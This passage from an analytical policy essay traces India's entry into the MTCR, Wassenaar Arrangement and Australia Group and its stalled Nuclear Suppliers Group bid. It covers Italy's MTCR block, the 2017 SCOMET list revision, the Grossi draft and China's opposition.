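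### Italy asks for more time

India formally applied in June 2015, after talks with the main member governments. It said that being outside the club had hurt its space programme, and that membership would raise its standing as a responsible state. On 22 September, the United States repeated its support in a joint statement with India. The 34 members met in Rotterdam from 5 to 9 October.

India did not get in. *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* (Davenport, 2015) cites an official at the meeting who said Italy had blocked the application, probably because of a bilateral dispute unrelated to missiles. India's foreign ministry said only that members had received the application well and that it "remains under consideration".

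The dispute went back to February 2012, when two Italian marines guarding an Italian merchant ship shot dead two Indian fishermen off the coast of Kerala. The marines said they had fired warning shots. Indian authorities arrested them, and the two governments quarrelled over the trial for years. Italy's foreign minister resigned over the affair in March 2013. At the time of the Rotterdam meeting, one of the marines, Salvatore Girone, was still living in the Italian embassy in India under bail conditions.

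Italy did not mention any of this in the meeting. Biswas's *What India has learnt about export control politics* reports the later account of a British official who was present. The official said that the Italian delegate raised Italy's flag and said the country needed more time to consider, but neither objected to the application nor announced a veto. Under the consensus rule, this was enough to block the application, and no one could require Italy to give a reason. Outside the meeting, Italy made clear to New Delhi that the marines were the main obstacle, according to The Wire's *India set to be member of Missile Technology Control Regime*. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, wrote that Italy had lobbied against India for several months.

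Nine other countries had applied, and the members admitted none of them. The official who spoke to Davenport said Russia had objected to several eastern European candidates, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The MTCR had not admitted anyone since Bulgaria in 2004.

India had prepared its case on export controls and persuaded most members, but it had not expected an unrelated quarrel to decide the outcome. Biswas therefore advised New Delhi to negotiate "quid pro quo deals" with governments that were still undecided. Other states had already considered such trades. A leaked diplomatic cable from the time of Latvia's application mentioned talk of the EU supporting Kazakhstan's entry to the Australia Group in return for Russia supporting the remaining EU countries at the MTCR.

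The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* includes reform proposals that recommend admitting states on the basis of criteria, partly to stop members from blocking applications for unrelated political reasons. Criteria would make such a block more embarrassing but would not prevent it while the consensus rule remained, since a government could still ask for more time.

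### The Hague Code and the silent deadline

The quarrel with Italy eased in May 2016. On 3 May, the international tribunal in The Hague hearing the case said that India and Italy should cooperate so that India's Supreme Court could relax Girone's bail conditions and let him await the outcome at home. The Indian government told the court it had no objection, and Girone flew home at the end of the month. India could let him go without giving up its legal claim because the tribunal had not yet ruled on the main dispute.

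On 2 June India also announced that it had subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, becoming the 138th state to do so. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that MTCR members launched in 2002. Because the MTCR covers only exports, the Code was meant to cover the missiles that states build for themselves. India had taken part in the negotiations but did not subscribe at the time.

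States that subscribe to the Code promise to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their stocks where possible. They also promise not to help other countries' ballistic missile programmes, to notify each other before launches, and to declare their missile policies annually. Arms Control Association's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016) notes that India was already giving Pakistan at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement.

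The Code required more reporting from India and a promise of restraint that India could interpret for itself. The foreign ministry said that subscribing would not affect national security in any way. According to the Indian news site Scroll.in, the ministry also clarified that the programme for the Agni, India's main family of nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, would continue. Subscribing was not a formal condition of MTCR membership. Brazil has been a member since 1995 and has not subscribed, out of concern for its space programme.

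By then the Netherlands, which chaired the MTCR, had written to the members proposing that they admit India without waiting for the next plenary, in October. It used a silent procedure. "If you don't say anything, it is taken as approval," the Brazilian ambassador in New Delhi told The Wire. The Wire called the method unusual. Diplomats from four member states told Busvine, a Reuters correspondent, that governments had ten days to object and that none had done so by the deadline, Monday 6 June. The Deccan Herald gave the deadline as 7 June.

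Whichever date is right, the ten days must have begun at the end of May, within a day or two of Girone's return. Italy never publicly confirmed that it had blocked India over the marines, but this timing is strong evidence that it had. The procedure may also have helped. Italy had stopped the application in Rotterdam by asking for more time, but this time a government that did not formally object within the ten days was taken to have consented.

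Modi and Obama met in Washington on 7 June and said in a joint statement that they looked forward to India's "imminent entry" into the MTCR. India had some reason to hurry, because the NSG was to consider its separate application in Seoul later that month. An official familiar with the MTCR bid told the Arms Control Association that strengthening the NSG application was one of India's main motives for joining. The Brazilian ambassador expected MTCR membership to help "only laterally". The NSG meeting ended on 24 June without admitting India.

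Three days later, India's foreign secretary, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, signed the accession document in New Delhi before the French, Dutch and Luxembourg ambassadors, according to DW's *India joins missile export control regime* (2016). The chair declared India the 35th member the same day in a notice on the MTCR website (2016). In a statement carried in narendramodi.in's *India joins Missile Technology Control Regime* (2016), India thanked each of the 34 existing members for their support, which now included Italy's.

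### What India accepted and what it kept

| Subject | As an adherent, from 2008 | As a member, from June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and control list | Followed them on its own declaration | Follows them and has a vote on changes |
| Other states' refusals | Members could share information if they chose | Receives denial notices and must consult before undercutting one |
| Its own refusals | No duty to report them | Shares them with the other members |
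| New applicants | No say | Can block them |
| Buying controlled items | Each supplier decided case by case | Each supplier decides case by case |
| Its own missiles | No limit | No limit |

The main new obligations thus concerned information. India's officials joined the groups that meet alongside the annual plenary, where members exchange intelligence on missile programmes, compare licensing and enforcement practice, and review the technical list. Members' representatives also meet regularly in Paris. This mattered for India, Nayan and Kolås explain, because although state-owned companies build its missiles, private firms, some of them tiny, make many of the dual-use parts. When a buyer orders one of these parts, a licensing official in New Delhi can now find out whether another member has already refused the same buyer.

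How much information India receives depends on how faithfully the other members report. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 65% of MTCR members were not meeting their reporting obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's reform proposals.

Members did not ask India to reduce its missile force, stop testing, or accept a ceiling on range. The MTCR guidelines apply only to exports, but Busvine wrongly wrote, much as reports in 2008 had, that membership would limit India's missiles to a range of 300 km. Such a limit would have forced India to scrap most of its nuclear deterrent. India had been a target because it was building long-range missiles, and it joined with those missiles in service. In return, the other members could expect it to help keep similar missiles from spreading further.

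### Membership without a right to buy

Many observers expected India to gain technology. King's College London's *This time, no objection to India's MTCR membership* (2016) said that India would get access to some of the world's most advanced missile technology. India's government was more careful. In an answer published by the Ministry of External Affairs, a minister told parliament that membership was "expected to ease the access to high technology" for the space programme.

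The "missile bazaar" worry shows why the members had ruled out any entitlement to buy. If joining gave a state the right to buy rocket engines and guidance sets, states that wanted better missiles would gain the most by joining, and the club would supply the programmes it was founded to restrict. An exporting government therefore has to ask an Indian buyer the same questions after June 2016 as before. Under the practice the MTCR describes, it should still obtain a statement of how and where the buyer will use the item, and where necessary it can ask to inspect the item after delivery.

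Membership could still affect whether exports were approved. Sood, who accepts that it brings no preferential access, argues that it reassures other members about India's export controls and so makes approvals easier. National policies may also favour members even though the MTCR's guidelines do not. Under the 1993 American policy, Washington would not support space rockets in countries outside the MTCR, but would consider exports to members' peaceful launch programmes case by case. If American officials were still applying that distinction in 2015, India had some basis for its complaint that non-membership was hurting its space programme. But Washington would still decide on its own exports after India joined, and the MTCR could not guarantee approval.

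### Reward or political decision

India's supporters could present its admission as a reward for good conduct. By the time it joined, its export control law and aligned control lists were about a decade old, and it had formally adhered to the guidelines for nearly eight years. Nayan and Kolås argue that India was admitted only after every member had considered its non-proliferation credentials, and that it had built a strong system of law and enforcement. Their account is plausible but hard to check because the members' assessment of India's enforcement is confidential.

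A bad export record does seem to hurt an applicant's chances. Members rejected China's 2004 application over concerns that Chinese organisations were still supplying sensitive technology to missile programmes such as North Korea's, according to the Arms Control Association. If Indian companies had been doing the same, some member would probably have objected on those grounds, and Italy's complaint would not have been the only obstacle.

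But India's export control record cannot explain why members admitted it in June 2016 and not in October 2015. In those eight months, India subscribed to the Hague Code, which has little to do with export licensing, and let Girone go home, but there is no sign that its export controls improved.

The other explanation is that the United States got India in. Modi seemed to think so, telling Obama in the Oval Office on 7 June that he would be "forever grateful" for help with the MTCR and the NSG. The best evidence, though, is that Washington neither applied its published policy against admitting states like India nor used its veto to keep India out.

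American support did not guarantee India's admission. Two weeks after Washington publicly backed the MTCR application, Italy, a close US ally, blocked it at Rotterdam by asking for more time. In June 2016 the United States also supported India's NSG bid, which failed. China, an NSG member, opposed that bid. It was not a member of the MTCR, which the Deccan Herald counted as one reason India got in more easily there.

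On balance, politics explains India's admission better than its conduct does. India's record gave other governments a respectable reason to agree, and without it several might well have refused. But American policy allowed a state with nuclear missiles to join at all, and Italian policy determined when. Estonia and Latvia had pledged to follow the same guidelines and had no nuclear missiles, but Russia objected to their admission, and both are still adherents rather than members.

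## Joining the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, 2017 to 2018

India had already matched its control lists to those of the NSG and the MTCR. The lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group include many more goods with everyday civilian uses, from telecommunications equipment to industrial chemicals. Under the terms Obama set out in 2010, India had to control all of these goods before it could join, which meant rewriting its own list.

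### The 2017 revision

India calls its national control list SCOMET, for special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies. The government published its first such list in 1995 and the first under the SCOMET name in 2001, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2025). The trade ministry replaced the whole list on 24 April 2017. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *Amendment in Table A of Schedule 2 and Appendix 3 of ITC(HS)* (2017) superseded nine earlier notifications and took effect on 1 May, so exporters had a week to read more than 200 pages.

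Two of the changes followed Wassenaar's lists. The notification filled Category 6 of the SCOMET list, for munitions, which had been empty and marked "Reserved". The new category replaced a separate list of military stores that India had used to control arms exports. The old list had 17 broad categories and the new one has 22, in line with Wassenaar's, according to IDSA's *Changes in the SCOMET List* (2017), an analysis from a New Delhi defence think tank. Category 8 was new and has the same headings as Wassenaar's dual-use list, in the same order, from special materials through electronics, computers, telecommunications and lasers to aerospace and propulsion.

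For the Australia Group, the ministry rewrote the category for micro-organisms and toxins and extended the one for chemicals. Chemexcil (2017), an export promotion body for the chemical industry, told its members that India was aligning itself with two clubs it wished to join.

The notification also specified which office licenses which items. The Department of Atomic Energy handles nuclear items, the Department of Defence Production handles munitions, and the Directorate General of Foreign Trade handles most of the rest. Before a company can export lethal arms, it needs a certificate signed and stamped by the buyer's government, and defence officials must consult the foreign ministry, the relevant armed service and other agencies. For most components, they consult the foreign ministry only if the destination is on its "negative list". India sets these procedures itself, though Wassenaar's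 members agree on which items to control.

### One chip, from the Wassenaar list to an Indian licence

An analogue-to-digital converter is a chip that turns a continuous signal, such as a radar echo, into numbers that a computer can process. Medical scanners and mobile networks also use them. Wassenaar's members control exports of the fastest and most precise converters, which fall under the electronics category of their control list.

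From May 2017, a company in Bengaluru with an order for fast converters from an instrument maker abroad would have to check whether Category 8 lists the chip. If it does, the company would have to apply to the Directorate General of Foreign Trade for a licence and attach a certificate stating who will use the chips and for what. A public notice from the Directorate (2017) gives officials from other ministries 30 days to comment, less time than before. The company may also need a licence to send the design abroad, because Category 8 also covers technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item.

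Even if the converter is too slow to be on the list, the company may still not be free to ship it, because the same notice introduced a catch-all rule for unlisted goods that might go into weapons of mass destruction, missiles or a "military end use". According to the legal publisher Chambers, the last phrase caused confusion because it seemed very broad and came without guidelines. In September the government changed it to "military use" and added a definition.

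By December the Wassenaar entry had changed. *The export control regimes*, a chapter by Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues in the 2018 yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, records that the plenary which admitted India also clarified the controls on analogue-to-digital converters and non-volatile memory chips, and relaxed those on digital computers. A state that has aligned its list therefore has to keep updating it. India now publishes an annual update, and the one issued by the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (2024) gave industry 30 days to adjust. India has also added controls under a heading of its own, Category 7, which once held its older electronics entries and now covers "certain emerging technologies" in the Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *SCOMET List 2025* (2025).

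If the Directorate refuses the licence, India, as a member, must report the refusal when its reasons relate to Wassenaar's purposes. The detail required depends on how the list classifies the chip. For most dual-use items, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) ask members to report refusals in aggregate twice a year, giving the destination country, the item and the reason but not the buyer's name. An official in another member state therefore could not use the report to recognise the same buyer. Members report each refusal separately and identify the buyer, within 60 days, only for items on two shorter lists, "sensitive" and "very sensitive".

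If a member approves a sale of those items that is essentially identical to one another member refused in the previous three years, it must tell the other members, again within 60 days. This is weaker than the other clubs' no-undercut policy because the member need not consult anyone before approving the sale.

### What the two clubs ask of a candidate

| Subject | Wassenaar Arrangement | Australia Group |
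|---|---|---|
| Force of the criteria | Members take them into account, among other factors | A candidate must meet all of them, without exception |
| Industry | Produces or exports arms or industrial equipment | Makes, exports or tranships listed items |
| Control lists | Uses the club's lists as a reference | Controls every item on the club's lists |
| Treaties | Adherence to the NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions | Party "in good standing" to the biological and chemical weapons conventions |
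| Other clubs | Follows the policies and lists of the other three | No requirement |
| Enforcement | "Fully effective" export controls | Adequate licensing and enforcement, with penalties the state is willing to impose |

Wassenaar's members also adopted a guide for applicants in 2014. It suggests that a candidate submit a file describing, among other things, what controlled goods it makes, the number and destinations of export licences it has issued in recent years, how it updates its lists, and how it investigates violations. India's new list, which Bauer and colleagues call "another hurdle" cleared, provided only part of this information.

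The harder problem was the NPT, and Wassenaar's documents are inconsistent about it. A summary that members agreed in 1998 says a state "must" maintain suitable policies, "including adherence to relevant non-proliferation regimes and treaties". A strict reading of that could have kept India out. The criteria in the founding document are looser, and name the NPT within one of several factors that members consider "as an index" of what the candidate could contribute. The 2014 guide is looser still. It includes a question about which disarmament and non-proliferation treaties the state has joined, but does not name any as necessary.

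Wassenaar members could count India's absence from the NPT against it and still admit it. In its favor, India followed the NSG's guidelines, belonged to the MTCR, was a party to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, and had adopted Wassenaar's control lists. It needed no formal exemption like the one the NSG had granted for nuclear trade in 2008.

Flexible wording cannot fully explain India's admission to Wassenaar. As Hibbs points out, the NSG's guidance also treats NPT compliance as one factor among others, yet India is still outside the NSG. A more likely reason is that the NPT matters less to Wassenaar's work. Nuclear suppliers rely on the treaty's promises and inspections when they sell a reactor, but the treaty does not cover sales of tanks or lasers. A government could therefore admit India to Wassenaar without conceding anything about nuclear trade.

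### India's record on chemical and biological weapons

The Australia Group's criteria leave less room for judgement. They require a country to be party to the two conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, as all members are, but they do not require it to be party to the NPT.

India did not object to the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, unlike the NPT, apply the same prohibition to every member. It has belonged to the first since 1974 and to the second since it came into force in 1997. That year India declared a stockpile of mustard agent, and it finished destroying it under international inspection in 2009.

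India joined the Australia Group having destroyed its chemical weapons under the same rules as everyone else, whereas it had joined the MTCR with long-range missiles in service. Australia Group members still had to judge how well India's export controls worked, but they did not have to decide whether to accept a weapons programme.

### The decisions of December 2017 and January 2018

The Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to admit India before the Australia Group did. Its members met in Vienna on 6 and 7 December 2017 and agreed that India could join once it had completed the formalities. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017), India's ambassador in Vienna, Renu Pall, exchanged letters with the French chair, Jean-Louis Falconi, on 8 December. In a statement published as the Embassy of India, Tokyo's *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement*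 (2017), India thanked all 41 existing members and singled out Japan and France for their work as co-rapporteurs in preparing the application.

The members reviewed "a number of" applications at that meeting and admitted only India, their first new member since Mexico about six years earlier. Their statement confirmed that the existing criteria "continue to apply". The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) used the same words a year later, when it was only reviewing applications, so the phrase was probably not meant as an assurance that India had received no special treatment. The members did not explain in either statement how they weighed the NPT.

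The Australia Group considered India's case at its annual plenary in Paris in June 2017. Members expressed "very strong support", according to the Australia Group (2018), but the meeting ended without a decision. They reached consensus between meetings, and India joined on 19 January 2018. The announcement welcomed India's "commitment to bring" its controls into line with the group's, which sounds like a promise, but the group's published criteria require a candidate to have already adopted its guidelines and to control its listed items already. The wording may just be diplomatic, since India had revised its control list nine months before. By 2025, neither the Australia Group nor the Wassenaar Arrangement had admitted another state.

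### Why neither bid was blocked

Bauer and colleagues suggest that these admissions may have been easier because China belongs to neither club and India had settled its dispute with Italy. The membership lists confirm that China is in neither club, so it could not lead the opposition to India from inside them, as it had at the NSG in 2016. After the Wassenaar decision, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that different mechanisms had different roles and different criteria for new members. That allowed China to play down India's success without changing its position on the NSG.

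Italy belongs to both clubs and could have blocked India's entry to either, as it had at the MTCR in 2015. But when Prime Minister Paolo Gentiloni visited India in October 2017, he expressed support for its "intensified engagement" with Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the NSG.

Russia is a founding member of Wassenaar but does not belong to the Australia Group. It had objected to several eastern European candidates at the MTCR, but had no such objection to India. NDTV (2017) reports that Russia gave "strong support" to India's "earliest admission" to Wassenaar and the NSG in a declaration after talks between Modi and President Vladimir Putin in June 2017. Orissa Post's *India’s chances ‘very good’ on Wassenaar membership* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called India's chances "very good" on the first day of the December plenary. The Indian Defence Review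 also lists the United States, France and Germany as supporters, and few applicants in 2017 could have counted on both the United States and Russia.

China's absence probably helped India, but less than it first appears. The five governments with the most serious objections to the 2008 nuclear waiver, including Austria and New Zealand, all belong to both Wassenaar and the Australia Group. Any of them could have asked for more time. Some may have, since the Australia Group took several months after its plenary to reach consensus, but none kept India out. Their concern in 2008 was the full-scope safeguards condition, which neither admission loosened.

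### A vote on semiconductors

Wassenaar is the club whose lists cover chips and the equipment for making them. Since December 2017, India has been able to propose changes to those entries and to block changes proposed by others. It also chaired the 2023 plenary (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes*, 2023). India formally has the same say over the shared list as the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia.

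India's vote does not cover rules that members make for themselves, and members can control more than the list contains. India therefore has no say in the American restrictions on AI chips.

Joining changed what other members report about India, because Wassenaar's notifications cover only sales to non-members. Before December 2017, a member that refused an Indian buyer a listed chip for reasons related to the arrangement's purposes had to report the refusal. When India joined, this routine reporting on it as a destination ended, and India began reporting on sales to non-members. Members can still ask one another about a particular sale to India through diplomatic channels.

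## The NSG bid, 2016 to 2026: why India is still outside

By January 2018 India belonged to every supplier club except the NSG, which other governments had founded in response to India's first nuclear test. India applied to the NSG in May 2016, before any of the other three clubs had admitted it, and the NSG has still not done so. The group's rules leave it unclear whether a state outside the NPT can join, and although Indian officials usually blame China, other governments also had doubts.

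### The five factors of 2001

The NSG adopted its guidance on candidates for membership in May 2001, at a plenary in Aspen. Hibbs writes that some members already expected India to apply one day, once it was richer and had American backing. The guidance gives members five factors to consider, which the NSG also lists in its public description.

| Factor | India's position in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Can supply items on the NSG's lists, including items in transit | Yes |
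| Adheres to the guidelines and acts in accordance with them | Promised to in 2008; formally an adherent from May 2016 |
| Enforces a domestic export control law that gives effect to the guidelines | Had the law; members' views of its enforcement are confidential |
| Adheres to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an "equivalent" agreement, and fully complies with it | Party to none of the named treaties |
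| Supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery vehicles | Disputed |

India could make a respectable case on everything except the treaty factor, where on a plain reading it falls short. It is less clear how much that matters, because members only have to consider the factor along with the others and could admit a candidate that fails it. The word "equivalent" might also help India, if members accepted its safeguards agreement and its promises of 2005 and 2008 as equivalent to a treaty. That would be generous, because the NPT and the regional treaties commit states in India's position to having no nuclear weapons, and India has made no such commitment.

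The NSG's membership guidance is looser than the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* (December 2016) suggests when it states that membership "currently requires" good standing under the NPT. France set a precedent for nuclear-armed members outside the treaty, since it helped found the NSG in 1975 but did not join the NPT until 1992. However, France never had to apply. The other suppliers wanted it inside because it could have undercut them, and the group had no membership factors at the time.

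Members also have a practical reason to care about the NPT. Hibbs explains that under the treaty the recognised nuclear powers may not help other states get nuclear weapons, the other parties may not acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check that civil material is not diverted. Governments that admitted India would instead be relying on Indian law and policy, which a future Indian government could change.

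### Two applications and the Seoul plenary

India had accepted the NSG's guidelines in 2008, but it technically became an adherent only on 9 May 2016, according to India Writes' *India's NSG Bid*. It applied for membership on 12 May. Pakistan declared its adherence on 18 May and applied the next day, according to IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*. Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India. From then on, members had difficulty discussing one application without the other.

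Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the NSG and now heads the IAEA, recommended an extraordinary session on the two applications before the regular plenary in Seoul on 23 and 24 June. Meanwhile, Obama and Modi had begun a "high-level push" for India, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Consider Indian Bid* (2016). Modi lobbied Switzerland and Mexico, which had reservations about admitting a state outside the NPT, and sources told The Wire that both had changed their minds. Jaishankar, India's foreign secretary, made an unannounced trip to Beijing and then lobbied delegations in Seoul between meetings.

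China did not change its position. On 23 June its delegates spent five hours raising technical obstacles, according to The Wire's *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames ‘One Country’ for Tripping It Up*. That night the members held a special session of about three hours on future participation in the group. As it began, Modi was meeting President Xi Jinping in Tashkent, on the sidelines of a regional summit.

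The plenary ended the next day without a decision. According to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016), the members said only that they would continue to discuss the "technical, legal and political aspects" of participation by states outside the NPT. That wording favoured China because the group had agreed only to keep discussing non-NPT states as a category, when India had asked for a decision on its own membership.

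### China's demand for criteria first

At a further meeting in Vienna on 11 November, China said members should first agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT and only then consider individual applications (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process*, 2016). It said the formula had to be "non-discriminatory" and could not weaken the authority of a non-proliferation regime with the NPT "as its cornerstone".

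Pakistan also wanted criteria that would apply to every applicant. India wanted members to consider India's qualifications alone.

There is a fair case for general criteria, because without them large members can admit their friends, shut out their rivals and call each decision a judgement on the merits. China was not the only member that wanted them. At least 12 of the 48 members called for a criteria-based approach in November, according to an unnamed source in *Setback for India As Consensus Eludes NSG Meeting*, an account from CRSS, a Pakistani research centre. The 12 included Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which had resisted the 2008 waiver and had no evident interest in helping Pakistan.

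The same criteria could still produce different results for India and Pakistan, however. Suppose the members required twenty years without a serious leak of nuclear technology. Pakistan confirmed in 2004 that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A strict version of that test might have admitted India and kept Pakistan waiting, without naming either. China's demand went well beyond a fair procedure and concerned the outcome. Hibbs reports that China made clear it would not approve India's application without in effect opening the way for Pakistan's.

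China's sequence had no deadline, and its first step, agreeing on criteria, required consensus. Any member that disliked the likely result could hold up the criteria and never have to vote against India. The condition about the NPT gave China a further reason to refuse, because almost any formula for admitting states outside the treaty could be said to weaken it. China's concern for the regime's authority would be more convincing if China had not kept exporting reactors to Pakistan over many members' objections.

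India has a stronger procedural case for being judged on its own than critics tend to acknowledge. Under the 2001 guidance, members weigh the factors for a particular candidate, and the guidance does not require them to agree on new criteria before considering an application. The other three clubs also later judged India on its own. It is not unfair for a supplier club to treat two applicants differently when their export records differ so much.

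India's energy argument for membership was much weaker. In a statement after Seoul, published in The Hindu's *Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest*, the foreign ministry said that the application had "acquired an immediacy" because India planned to have 40% non-fossil generating capacity by 2030. Hibbs found the claim that India needed membership to meet its climate targets "hardly credible", since the waiver already let it import reactors and fuel. India passed the 40% mark in 2021 while still outside the NSG, and nuclear power made up only a small part of its non-fossil capacity.

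### The Grossi draft

South Korea's Song Young-wan, who had taken over as chair, asked Grossi to consult the members and outline a solution. Grossi worked closely with American officials. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a two-page draft note in which the chair would ask any applicant outside the NPT to confirm nine commitments. The draft was an attempt to meet China's demand for general criteria in a form that India could accept quickly. The Arms Control Association obtained and published the text.

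| Commitment in the draft | India's position in December 2016 |
|---|---|
| Separate current and future civil facilities from the rest | Completed its list of reactors in 2014 |
| Declare all civil facilities to the IAEA | Had declared those it chose to call civil |
| Have a safeguards agreement for declared civil facilities, and for future ones that the IAEA and the applicant find eligible | Agreement in force since 2009; India alone chose the facilities |
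| Have an Additional Protocol covering civil facilities | In force since 2014, in a limited version |
| Keep imported items, and anything derived from them, out of uninspected facilities | Already confined to inspected facilities under the waiver |
| Conduct no nuclear explosive test | A moratorium that India said it had a right to end |
| Describe its plans and policies in support of the test ban treaty | Had not signed the treaty, and the draft did not require it to |
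| Support non-proliferation, disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy | Already its stated policy |
| Join a consensus of all other members on any other application from outside the NPT | New |

Several of these items require the applicant to "have" an agreement "in force" or to "have provided" a declaration, as one would write criteria for a state that had already met them. The Arms Control Association concluded that the draft required nothing of India beyond what it had promised before the 2008 waiver. That is nearly right, though the promise about rival applicants was new, and a commitment not to test could be read as firmer than a moratorium. The draft also mentioned the IAEA in connection with which future facilities would qualify, a decision India had always made alone. But these were loosely worded political assurances, and India could probably have signed them without changing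 anything it did.

The draft was no easier for Pakistan's supporters to accept. Members exempted India from the full-scope safeguards condition in 2008 but have never exempted Pakistan. If both states had made the draft's nine commitments and joined, India could have bought reactors from any willing member, while Pakistan would still have needed a separate exemption.

Members discussed the draft informally in Vienna in the week of 20 December, a month before Obama left office, and did not adopt it. One government objected on procedural grounds, according to Hibbs, who does not name it. Others suspected that the plan favoured India over Pakistan. The Arms Control Association attributes the failure to "principled opposition from several key NSG states", some of which objected to the draft's contents and some to how Grossi and the chair were handling it. The draft asked too little for governments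 that wanted stricter conditions for membership, while those that wanted parity for Pakistan could see that India would get in first.

### What a seat should cost

The dispute over the conditions for membership was mostly about nuclear testing. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016) reports, citing diplomats, that several states had already suggested making signature of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) one of the common criteria. Every NSG member had signed the treaty, but India and Pakistan had not. The draft asked them only to describe their policies towards it.

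The Arms Control Association argued that the NSG was wasting a chance to bring both countries into the treaty. The treaty lets a party withdraw if its supreme national interests are at stake, so either country could have signed and still left if, for example, the other tested first. The association also criticised the draft's response to a test, under which members would hold consultations that "can result" in a halt to transfers or an end to membership. Japan had just obtained stricter terms from India on its own. Under a side note to their 2016 agreement, an Indian test would automatically suspend their nuclear cooperation.

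The criticism of the penalty seems right, and the consensus rule strengthens it. Once India was a member, that rule would ordinarily let it block its own expulsion, so the members would have to agree on an automatic penalty before admitting it.

The demand that India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to assess. Membership was one of the few things the suppliers still had to offer after 2008, so it made sense to ask for something in return. But India had refused to sign even when it was under American sanctions and largely cut off from nuclear trade, and by 2016 it had access to that trade. It was therefore unlikely to sign in exchange for a seat and a vote, and if it refused, the members would get neither its signature nor its participation.

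The association also warned that admitting India would drive Pakistan to keep pace with India's weapons programme, as it believed the waiver had done. This argument is weaker for membership, because the waiver could free domestic uranium for weapons but a seat in the NSG brings no extra uranium. Pakistan might still react to the loss of status, but India's capacity to make weapons wouldn't change much immediately after it joined.

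Underlying this disagreement is whether the NSG should judge a candidate only as an exporter or also as a state with nuclear weapons, a question the 2001 factors never settled. MTCR members had judged India as an exporter and let it keep its missiles. Several NSG members were unwilling to treat its nuclear weapons the same way, in a group whose rules are closely tied to the NPT.

### The rival's veto and the pledge not to use it

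India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and whichever joined the NSG first could veto the other's admission. Hibbs reports that officials and observers raised this concern in 2016 and were still raising it in 2024. There was already a precedent in 2016, because Italy had just held up India's application to a similar club, the MTCR, over a dispute about two marines.

Grossi's answer was the last of the nine commitments, in which the applicant would accept an "understanding" that it would "join a consensus of all other Participating Governments on the merits" of any other application from a state outside the treaty. India would therefore not block Pakistan if every other member was ready to admit it.

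The pledge constrains India only narrowly. It takes effect when all the other members agree, so a single other government asking for more time would release India from it. India might easily persuade one of its close partners in the group to do so. The words "on the merits" also leave room to argue that the merits are still in dispute. And the pledge covers only applications for membership, while Pakistan would also need an exemption from the full-scope condition before it could trade freely. India could let Pakistan in and then block the exemption without breaking the pledge.

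Hibbs has a different objection, that such a promise would compromise the consensus rule in a very important decision. This seems less serious, because a state that gives up one use of its veto in advance does no obvious damage to the vetoes of the others, and governments often promise their votes in exchange for something. The main weakness of the promise is that it would be hard to enforce. If India broke it, the other members' only remedy would be collective action against India, which India could also block.

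Admitting India and Pakistan on the same day would prevent either from vetoing the other, because neither would be a member when the decisions were made. It would also mean admitting Pakistan, which has little record of running nuclear trade controls and which, Hibbs writes, some suppliers do not consider ready. China's insistence on linking the two applications therefore protects Pakistan from an Indian veto more reliably than any pledge could, but it also keeps both states out.

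### Whether China alone stopped India

India's foreign ministry blamed the outcome at Seoul on procedural hurdles "persistently raised by one country". Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Vikas Swarup, conceded that some others had raised procedural points but said no country apart from that one had opposed India's membership, as Rediff's *India to continue discussions with China on NSG membership* (2016) reports.

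Williams (2016), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that October, disagreed. Williams wrote that Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa had also opposed India's application, and that it failed mainly because these states and China were not convinced that India shared their views on non-proliferation. Before the Seoul meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had also claimed that many members shared China's stance.

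Most of these sources had an interest in how much opposition they reported. India wanted to show that it had nearly succeeded, and China did not want to look isolated. Still, the independent and partisan lists overlap considerably. Six of the seven states that Williams names are also among the 12 in the CRSS account of the November meeting, and South Asian Voices, a website for analysts from the region, lists the same six as holdouts. The seventh, South Africa, is missing from both later lists.

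The lists are less reliable on what each government wanted. Both accounts of November include Russia, which declared strong support for India's entry a few months later. A government can sincerely ask for criteria while telling New Delhi that it supports the bid. Swarup's claim may even have been literally true, if China alone said no outright and the others talked about procedure.

The 2008 waiver negotiations suggest how to reconcile these accounts. Four of the states that Williams names also objected then, but gave way rather than be the last holdout. In 2016 China was willing to be the last holdout, so the smaller objectors could keep their reservations without having to defend them against the United States alone. If China had dropped its opposition in Seoul, most of them would probably have given way again, though there is no way to be sure. On that reading, China was the decisive obstacle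 in 2016 but not the only one.

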